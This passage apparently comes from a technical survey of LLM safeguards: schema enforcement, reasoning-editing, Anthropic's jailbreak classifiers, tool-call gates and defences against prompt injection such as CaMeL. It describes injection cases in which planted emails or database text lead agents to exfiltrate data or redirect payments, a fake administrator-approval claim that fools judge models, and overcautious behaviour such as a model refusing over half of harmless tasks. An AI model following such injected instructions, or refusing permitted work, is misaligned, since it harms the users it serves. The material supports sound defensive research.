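A schema check does not verify that the values in a record are true. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returned a calendar record with the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The record satisfied the schema, so a calendar program would have booked the meeting for the wrong length of time.

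Masking can make such errors more common. Suppose "escalate" is the right action in the refund example. Masking makes it more likely, as Nguyen and colleagues proved it must, raising its probability from 20% to 29%. But masking also raises the probability of the wrong but valid answer from 5% to 71%, because it turns outputs that a validator would have rejected into records that the validator accepts.

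Ray found a similar pattern with three small models on simple reasoning tasks. Enforcing an answer-only schema raised the share of records that were valid from 61.5% to 100%. The share that were valid and correct barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%, while the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The schema had no field for reasoning, which may explain some of the errors.

In the calendar test, one small model produced 200 valid records out of 200 when the prompt merely asked for JSON, and 91.5% were correct. Enforcing the schema kept every record valid, but only 48.0% were correct, and nearly all the errors were wrong durations. The drop is puzzling because a mask that blocked only invalid records should have had almost nothing to block. Perhaps the engine also blocked some valid ways of writing the record, such as a different order of fields, and so pushed the model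 towards text it would not normally write.

Developers can add limits to a schema, such as a maximum meeting length of 120 minutes. If a validator applies the limit after generation, a duration of 180 causes an error that the harness can log for developers to investigate. If a mask applies it during generation, the model has to write a different number, and developers lose the only sign that something went wrong. Constrained decoding can also hide missing information. If a customer has not given a booking number and the schema requires six characters, the model will produce six characters anyway, so the schema should allow an empty value.

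Larger models also often produce wrong values. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the best model for each type of source got 83.0% of values exactly right for ordinary text, 67.2% for text extracted from images and 23.7% for meeting transcripts. One record listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". The scoring gave no credit for "United States" where the expected answer was "American", so some of these errors would be harmless. An application that pays invoices would still need to check the amounts against another source.

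### Editing the reasoning: answer engineering

A schema can require a reasoning field but cannot ensure that the reasoning in it is sound. *Answer Engineering* (Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia, 2026) describes software that tries to control the reasoning itself. The software monitors the text as the model writes it and intervenes when a passage matches a hand-written rule. It can replace the passage, go back and try other continuations until one passes the rules, or insert a required statement. The model then continues from the edited text as if the text were its own.

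Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia tested this on sudden hearing loss. Patients with damage to the inner ear or the auditory nerve need urgent treatment, often with steroids, while patients with something blocking sound on its way to the inner ear don't need steroids. Two tuning-fork tests help distinguish the conditions. The researchers generated 1,000 cases of each kind from templates and gave them to Meditron3-8B, an open medical model. They counted an answer as correct if it recommended steroids for a case of damage or didn't recommend them for a case of blockage.

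| Method | Correct, nerve-related cases | Correct, blocked-sound cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.5% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% |
| Reasoning with edits | 83.5% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

Asking the model to reason step by step mostly reduced errors in one group while adding them in the other, whereas editing improved results in both. Filtering complete candidate answers by the rules reached only 39.5% on the nerve-related cases and took longer than editing. But the baselines were weak. A program that always recommended steroids would average 50%, better than the model did with or without step-by-step reasoning.

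The rules also contain much of the medical knowledge the test requires. One rule prevents the conclusion that sound is blocked when the tuning-fork results contradict it, and another adds that nerve-related hearing loss needs urgent treatment. The rules never mention steroids, but they bring the model close to the right answer. Because the tuning-fork results determine the correct answer in every case, a short program that received them as data could have chosen the treatment without a language model. Editing would be more useful where the relevant facts appear only in free text, which this experiment did not test.

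The model often needed repeated correction. The software made about 17 edits per nerve-related case, and generation took 2.8 times as long as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In some failures, the model kept returning to an early diagnosis after the software had removed it. On nerve-related cases, the edits corrected 610 wrong answers but made 26 correct ones wrong. The finished text looks like continuous reasoning by the model, so an auditor would need a log of the edits to know which sentences came from the rules.

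The method requires control of the decoder, so it can't be used with most closed models. Like a keyword list, it also misses any mistake phrased in a way the rules don't cover.

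## Screening what goes in and comes out: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

A trained classifier can catch phrasings that a hand-written rule would miss. Anthropic uses such classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more recently to block help with cyberattacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version. Claude is already trained to refuse many dangerous requests, so the classifiers mainly defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round that training. The team concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field. A non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers at many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong, so an occasional leak would help them much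 less than a universal jailbreak.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

The classifiers start from a constitution, a list of rules in plain English. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry, and forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting how often the classifiers blocked harmless content.

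A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers expanded this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known styles of attack. They also had a model generate new attacks, and mixed in ordinary questions collected from contractors. They trained language models on this data to act as classifiers. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection.

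People write the policy as text, as they do with rules in prompts, and ordinary code stops the answer whatever Claude outputs, as with rules in code. But the decision to stop it depends on what the classifier learned from its examples. Unlike the airline's gate, the classifier also reads the user's own words, so the wording of a request can change the decision.

### Stopping an answer halfway

The 2025 version had two classifiers. One checked the prompt before Claude answered. The other estimated, after every token Claude generated, how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a threshold, the server stopped sending text. Checking only the finished answer would have been simpler, but users could not have read the answer as it was generated.

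The code that stops a flagged answer can fail even when the classifier is right. During testing, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that their server had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

Training a classifier to judge unfinished text is awkward, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer and a harmless one may both begin with the same sentence about cleaning the glassware. Ordinary training would push the score for that sentence towards 50%, even though nothing in it is dangerous. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoid this in the successor system by giving each position in the text a different weight in training:

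wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the harmfulness score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a setting fixed at 1. If three positions have scores of −3, −2 and 4, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 99.7%. In a harmful exchange, training therefore depends almost entirely on the passage scored most harmful, and hardly at all on the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the most confident false alarm, which is appropriate because a single alarm ends the answer.

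The running system smooths the scores with a moving average. Suppose the average starts at −4 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new token's score, and the server stops when the average rises above 0. One token that scores 6 raises the average only to −2, and the average falls again if the next token scores −4. Three tokens in a row that score 6 raise it to −2, −0.4 and then 0.88, so the server stops at the third.

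### From two classifiers to a cascade

The 2025 output classifier read answers without the questions that prompted them. An answer such as "about 40 grams per litre" could refer to pickling brine or to something dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation. It was more robust in their tests but needed 50% more computing than the two classifiers it replaced.

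To reduce computation, Anthropic arranged the classifiers in a cascade. The first classifier uses little compute and screens everything, passing only doubtful cases to a second that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on similar safeguards, traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images.

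In the first cascade, a small language model read every exchange and passed about 10% to a classifier roughly three times its size. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of that. Further reductions therefore had to come from the first stage.

The final version replaces the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already computes. At each token, the probe takes these numbers from all of the model's layers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion. Because the probe adds almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the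 average computation falls to about 0.055 units. This is an eighth of what the earlier cascade used, which matches the saving they report.

For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the answer continues, although the probe alone would have stopped it. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. For example, the probe more often flagged harmless scientific requests.

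The second stage of a cascade checks only what the first stage escalates, so it cannot catch harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the probe escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage stops 97% of those, the system stops about 95%. A developer who uses a closed model cannot add a probe and has to rely on the provider's.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic tested several versions, and its best results did not all come from the same one. In 2025, 183 active outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype, and could earn up to $15,000. None found a strategy that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product.

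Anthropic tested an improved version, trained to block chemical-weapons content, on synthetic attacks instead. Claude blocked 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports was not statistically significant. In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight chemical-weapons questions. Four succeeded on all eight, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

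In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
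| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is large and easy to believe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain. A simple one-sided test comparing one vulnerability in 198,000 queries with 13 in 695,000 gives p = 0.15, so the difference could be due to chance. The final design also received fewer attempts, about 1,700 hours' worth, and the designs protected different Claude models. Determined attackers have got past classifiers of this kind, including in Anthropic's own tests.

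Anthropic also says the final design's refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's. That figure compares 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals from 2025, a noisy estimate for a classifier with different rules. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

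The paper gives no figure for the final design that can be compared with the 95% reported in 2025. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier testers, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, and combining it with a classifier reduced this further. But these attacks were different from those behind the 95% figure, and people writing new attacks can adapt to the defence.

A developer who uses another company's model might instead install a general-purpose guardrail such as Meta's Llama Guard, a downloadable classifier for many kinds of harmful content, or NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for combining checks. The 2025 experiments don't help much in choosing between them, because Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a judge. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than the prompted judges, added fewer refusals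 and cost less. These results support training a classifier for a narrow, well-defined danger, but they don't show how well a general-purpose product covers many kinds of harm.

### Why most blocks can be mistaken

Very few requests to a public chatbot concern weapons. Suppose one in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier stops 95% of the harmful ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier stops 95 of them. If it also blocks 0.38% of the 999,900 harmless requests, it makes about 3,800 mistaken blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is:

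br / (br + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of harmful requests stopped, and f the false-block rate.

| False-block rate | Mistaken blocks per million requests | Correct blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Even with a false-block rate of one in 10,000, about half the blocks would be mistakes. The assumed share of harmful requests matters a great deal. If only one request in 100,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of blocks would be correct at a false-block rate of 0.05%. (The 0.050% that Cunningham and colleagues measured covers all refusals, so some of them may have been justified.)

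A cascade helps because harmful requests make up a larger share of what the second stage checks. If the probe escalates 55,000 of the million requests (5.5%), including all 100 harmful ones, that share rises from one in 10,000 to one in 550.

The harm from mistaken blocks depends on what happens after a request is blocked. If the user can rephrase the question or get an answer from another model, 500 mistaken blocks in a million requests may be acceptable in order to stop 95 dangerous ones. But if the company automatically closed the account of everyone whose request it blocked, most of the people who lost their accounts would be innocent.

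### What Anthropic uses now

Anthropic now uses a probe followed by a classifier on its strongest public models, at least for cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cyberattacks to a separate language model. The system then combines the two verdicts. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, tested these safeguards for roughly 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

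Fable 5.2, the current version, also checks every request, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The checks cover offensive cybersecurity, much of biology and a few kinds of AI development. In Claude's own apps, a blocked request normally goes to a less capable model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. Like the template answers in Ahn and Kim's briefing assistant, this fallback makes a false block less disruptive. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

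Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason with status code 200, which normally means success. A harness that checks only the status code could mistake a partial answer for a complete one. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so a passage in a retrieved document can cause a block even when the customer's question was harmless.

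### A fixed threshold and a learned boundary

Engineers choose the threshold, usually by testing the classifier on a collection of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The refusal rate also depends on the traffic. With the same setting, the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of Claude's real traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

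The refusal rate can be much higher than average for people who work in a sensitive field. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it could not yet reliably tell which ones were dangerous. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two independent tests of that model. Artificial Analysis found that it fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of a broad set of tasks, mostly on science questions. Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

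In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. A patient who asked Fable 5 to interpret a blood test might have got an answer from the fallback model in July and from Fable 5 itself a few weeks later, with no change to the question or the main model. The classifier still has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are very probably harmless.

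Some of the rules are easy to state. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in a program's source code, which defenders usually have, but not in the compiled program, which is often all an attacker has. Unlike with the airline's 24-hour rule, though, knowing this rule isn't enough to predict the verdict on a request that includes some source code and some compiled code. A developer may have to try the request to find out, and the result may change with the next update. Developers who depend on Fable should therefore rerun their regression tests whenever Anthropic changes the classifier.

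### What a stored score can prove

Suppose a log entry shows that an exchange scored 0.97 and that the server stopped it. To judge whether the server applied its own policy, an auditor also needs the threshold, the classifier version and the text the classifier read. The score does not mean there is a 97% probability that the user meant harm. As the base-rate example shows, most blocked requests could be harmless even if the classifier is very accurate.

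A single block is also weak evidence that a user means harm. At a false-block rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they seem, because a toxicologist who keeps asking about toxicology may be wrongly blocked many times. A low score does not prove that an exchange was harmless, since the classifier gives low scores to the attacks it misses. Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, and exempts some users from the real-time restrictions, so the record should include which checks applied to each request.

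When logging depends on a check, a failure of the check can go unnoticed, as happened in an incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the company's platforms for collecting human feedback, which about 50,000 people could access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no scores to review and no alerts.

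Anthropic could review the raw transcripts only because it had stored them separately from the classifier's results. It ran a newer model over every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate testing, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. A separate count of requests that reached the model without a classifier score could have exposed the gap within days.

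## Which rules a gate can guarantee: an email and payments assistant

Anthropic's classifiers assess text, so they sometimes miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. When an agent sends email or moves money, a developer can also put a gate in front of each tool call, and that gate can enforce some rules without error. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies those rules, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and makes transfers for its user.

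Ray gives the assistant three rules. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Code can check the payment cap with a running total and the revocation rule with a single flag. The personal-data rule requires judging whether an email contains personal data. Many payment systems also need a rule about where information came from, which Ray's example leaves out. For instance, the assistant might be allowed to pay an account number that the user supplied, but not one that appeared in a stranger's email.

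### Rules that code can count

Suppose the cap is $1,000. The gate keeps a separate total for each recipient and day. Transfers of $400 and $350 to a supplier on the same day bring that total to $750. If the assistant then proposes $300, the gate computes 750 + 300 = 1,050, blocks the call and leaves the total at $750, because no money moved. A $250 transfer later that day brings the total to exactly $1,000 and goes through. The date has to come from a trusted clock, since an assistant that supplied its own date could start a new total at any time.

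The cap is a safety property, a rule whose violations each happen at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterwards. Ray requires a gate to stop every violation, whatever the assistant proposes, and never to interfere with a run that keeps the rule. Ray proves that a gate that decides before each irreversible action can meet both requirements only for safety properties, and only if its memory and the facts available to it are enough to recognise the step that would break the rule. For every such rule, the gate meets both requirements by refusing that step.

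"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property. If the assistant pays on Monday and has no confirmation by Tuesday, the rule is not yet broken, because the confirmation could arrive on Wednesday. A gate that blocks the payment interferes with every run in which a confirmation would have followed, while one that allows it cannot get the money back if the confirmation never comes. Giving the gate more memory doesn't solve this, and Ray shows that letting it decide at random doesn't either.

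The theorem builds on older work about ordinary programs. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program run can enforce only safety properties. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described edit automata, which can enforce more because they can hold an action and release it later. An edit automaton could queue each payment until its confirmation arrived. Where payments cannot wait in a queue, the developer can change the rule to "no payment before its confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate can enforce with a list of confirmed payments.

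The gate guarantees only the rule as written. If the rule caps payments per recipient, an attacker who controls ten accounts can still take $10,000 a day unless the developer also caps the total across all recipients.

Developers can write these rules in policy languages such as AgentSpec and Progent, which check each proposed tool call against the rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) lists typical examples: refuse transfers above a threshold, restrict the agent to certain tools, or ask the user before deleting anything. Most of these rules depend only on the pending call and perhaps a flag set earlier, but a daily cap needs an engine that also stores totals.

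A large set of rules can contain one that never applies because of a mistake in its conditions. Ray proves that no program can detect this in every case if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up. Caps, rate limits and revocation rules need only counters that go up, and if the language allows only these, a program can always determine whether a rule can ever apply.

### Rules that need a judgement

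If a perfect detector of personal data existed, a gate could enforce the email rule as exactly as the cap. In practice, a model has to score each email, and the gate blocks those that score at or above a threshold. Suppose four emails that break the rule score 90, 80, 60 and 20, and four permitted ones score 70, 30, 10 and 5. A threshold of 50 misses one violation and blocks one permitted email. Lowering it to 20 catches every violation but blocks two permitted emails. Raising it to 75 blocks no permitted emails but misses two violations.

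The statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that any given miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate. No threshold, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can go below that rate. To reduce both kinds of error, a developer has to give the judge more information or find a judge that uses the same information better.

Calibration chooses the threshold from examples. The developer collects n known violations, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position

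k = ⌊(n + 1) × δ / H⌋

where δ is the acceptable chance that a violation gets through during a task, H is the maximum number of steps in the task, and the brackets mean rounding down. The reasoning for a single step is that a new violation from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps around the known scores. The chance that it scores below the one in position k is therefore at most k / (n + 1), which is no more than δ.

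If k rounds down to zero, no threshold is safe enough and the gate has to block everything. For a one-step task with 17 known violations and a 5% target, 18 × 0.05 is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. Meeting that target without blocking everything takes at least 19 known violations. A 20-step task requires 399 for the same target, but calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps avoids this increase.

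Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, messaging, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. The judges scored 97 user requests, which counted as permitted, and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. Ray split these items randomly 500 times, using half for calibration and half for testing. At a 5% miss target, every judge had to block everything, because half of the 35 violations was too few to calibrate for that target. The result therefore doesn't measure the judges' quality.

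When the target was to miss at most 10% of violations, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1% but blocked 78% of permitted requests. At a 20% target, it missed about 14%, but the upper confidence limit was 26%, so Ray does not count the target as met. The judges also saw only one-line instructions, without the surrounding conversation or tool results. Without that context, a request to transfer money can look the same whether it comes from the user or an attacker.

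### What happens after a block

The only way to learn what an agent does after the gate blocks it is to run the agent with the gate on, because a test on stored examples cannot show this. The agent might give up or propose another violation. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically without a gate, and receive identical scores from the judge, yet need different amounts of blocking once a gate is in place.

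Ray did so with a small agent, Qwen2.5 7B, on 949 attacked AgentDojo tasks per condition. Two models from the same family served as judges, each with its own threshold.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge stopped nearly all attacks, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls. Blocking that many calls at random would probably have prevented many attacks too. Still, successful attacks fell by 91% and completed tasks by only 29%, which suggests that the judge made some useful distinctions. The reduction with the 7B judge could be due to chance. The table can't be used to compare the two judges because their thresholds differed.

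The gate's downside was clearest in the office tasks, where none of the 560 attacks succeeded even without a gate. With the 3B judge, the gate still blocked 85% of calls, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Blocking also caused some attacks to succeed. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B gate, and five succeeded only with it. In those five, the blocked agent took a different path and followed an injected instruction there. With the 7B gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it.

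Error rates measured on ordinary inputs do not carry over to hostile ones, because calibration assumes that future violations will resemble the known ones and attackers have an incentive to make theirs look different. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to each of the 35 violations and kept the threshold at 0.5. Eight of the eleven judges tested this way missed significantly more violations, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B went from missing 23% to missing 80%.

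A calibrated gate can allow for an attacker if the developer knows how much an attack can raise the gate's miss rate. If the increase is at most η at each step, the limit on the risk per task rises from δ to δ + Hη. With a 5% target, ten steps and an η of three percentage points, the limit is 35%. Ray's experiment measured the effect of one crude phrase, so the true η for those judges may be much higher. Such attacks don't affect the gates for the cap and the revocation rule, because those gates never read the text.

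### Rules about where data came from

Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs of a banking assistant. In both, the assistant reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and then sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in an email that says "pay the March difference" and contains a prompt injection. A gate can distinguish the two transfers only if it has information about where the account number came from.

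Some judges can use that information if they receive it. Ray showed three Qwen2.5 models 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call followed an instruction from the user, and the other, which was unauthorised, followed an instruction from a tool's output. The 7B model gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. The 3B model did so in 15 pairs and tied the other 108, and the 0.5B model did so in none. A false claim about the source can still deceive a judge. Software that itself records where each value came from doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the text.

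CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this for the agent's whole run. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the agent between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together. A privileged model sees the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program that carries out the task. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, a quarantined model with no access to tools reads the text and returns a value, so the privileged model does not see the text.

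Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and calls the transfer function. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, that instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards email. An attacker can still change the account number, since the program takes it from the email.

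The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, and passes the labels on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels. The policy might require that the recipient's account number come from the user, which would block a transfer to the attacker's account but also the payment of a genuine invoice from a new supplier.

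### What CaMeL achieves and costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original evaluation, in which CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. Later tests confirm the security, but most find a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran the banking tasks with two models, with the policy checks on and off. The last column counts only the runs that finished.

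| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, checks off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2, checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Fixing the plan in advance stopped over 99% of these attacks. The policy checks stopped the few that remained, but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The benchmark understates the value of these checks because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so it fails as soon as the plan is fixed. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would instead try to change a value, such as the account number on the invoice, and only the checks prevent that.

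*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks (30%) and that none of 629 attacks succeeded against it. Progent completed 59 tasks (61%). *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which adds tasks from another benchmark, found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks with a utility score of 31.0%, while Progent blocked 88.4% with a score of 93.7%. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run and Progent took 4.3. The two papers report similar utility for CaMeL but different utility for Progent, probably because Progent's results depend on the rules someone writes for it.

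Estimates of CaMeL's overhead vary with the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured average times of 165 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B, both at least ten times as long as without a defence.

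Many of the lost tasks cannot be planned in advance. If a user writes "do what Anna's email asks", the right tool calls depend on the email, but the privileged model must choose them without reading the email. In one of Garby and colleagues' runs with the checks off, the model worked around this by writing a program that could carry out any instruction in a file, including an attacker's.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. For example, inserting untrusted text into a longer string could make it count as trusted. Information can also leak through a branch that the program does not take. If a program changes a public variable only when the account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is not low. CaMeL misses this leak because it adds the secret label only when the variable changes.

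Their own system closes such gaps with an interpreter whose label tracking they proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An agent built on it completed 75% of the ordinary banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The agent completes more tasks than CaMeL partly because it can declare in its plan, before reading anything, that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. Both successful attacks exploited this. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent such attacks, because the user did authorise payment according to that file.

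### Several agents, whole plans and screens

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

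To fix this, the researchers send instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the new protocol. These tests used no policies on labels, so they cover attacks on the plan but not on the values within it.

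The loss in task success seems to shrink as models improve. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The new protocol lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

Results from recent models also show the limits of AgentDojo as a test. With no defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks. Only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5, but it also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a known security benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as proof of immunity, since a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed in advance, so they don't show how a model would hold up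 against real attackers, who can keep trying until something works.

CaMeL produces a complete program before the first tool call, so software can inspect the whole program. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, maps all possible paths through the program and checks rules against each one, including rules like "every payment is eventually confirmed". If any path contains a payment with no confirmation after it, CaMeLoT rejects the program and asks the model to repair it. The check establishes only that the program includes the confirmation step, so a payment could still go unconfirmed if the confirmation service failed.

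In a simulated security team, one rule required the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express. CaMeLoT could also check 22 of CaMeL's 28 existing security policies in advance. Most of the rest depend on facts known only during the run, such as who currently has access to a file.

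*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The defended agent uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one. The plan has to include branches for whatever might appear on the screen, such as a cookie banner. An attacker who displays a fake banner can't add a step, but can steer the program into an existing branch. Such attacks got past the extra defences in the study.

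### Tracking origins without fixing the plan

FORGE also tracks where data came from, but it lets the agent decide on each step as it goes. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links from each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action takes effect, FORGE evaluates the developer's rules against the graph. The rules are in Datalog, a language originally designed for querying databases. One of them reads:

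`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

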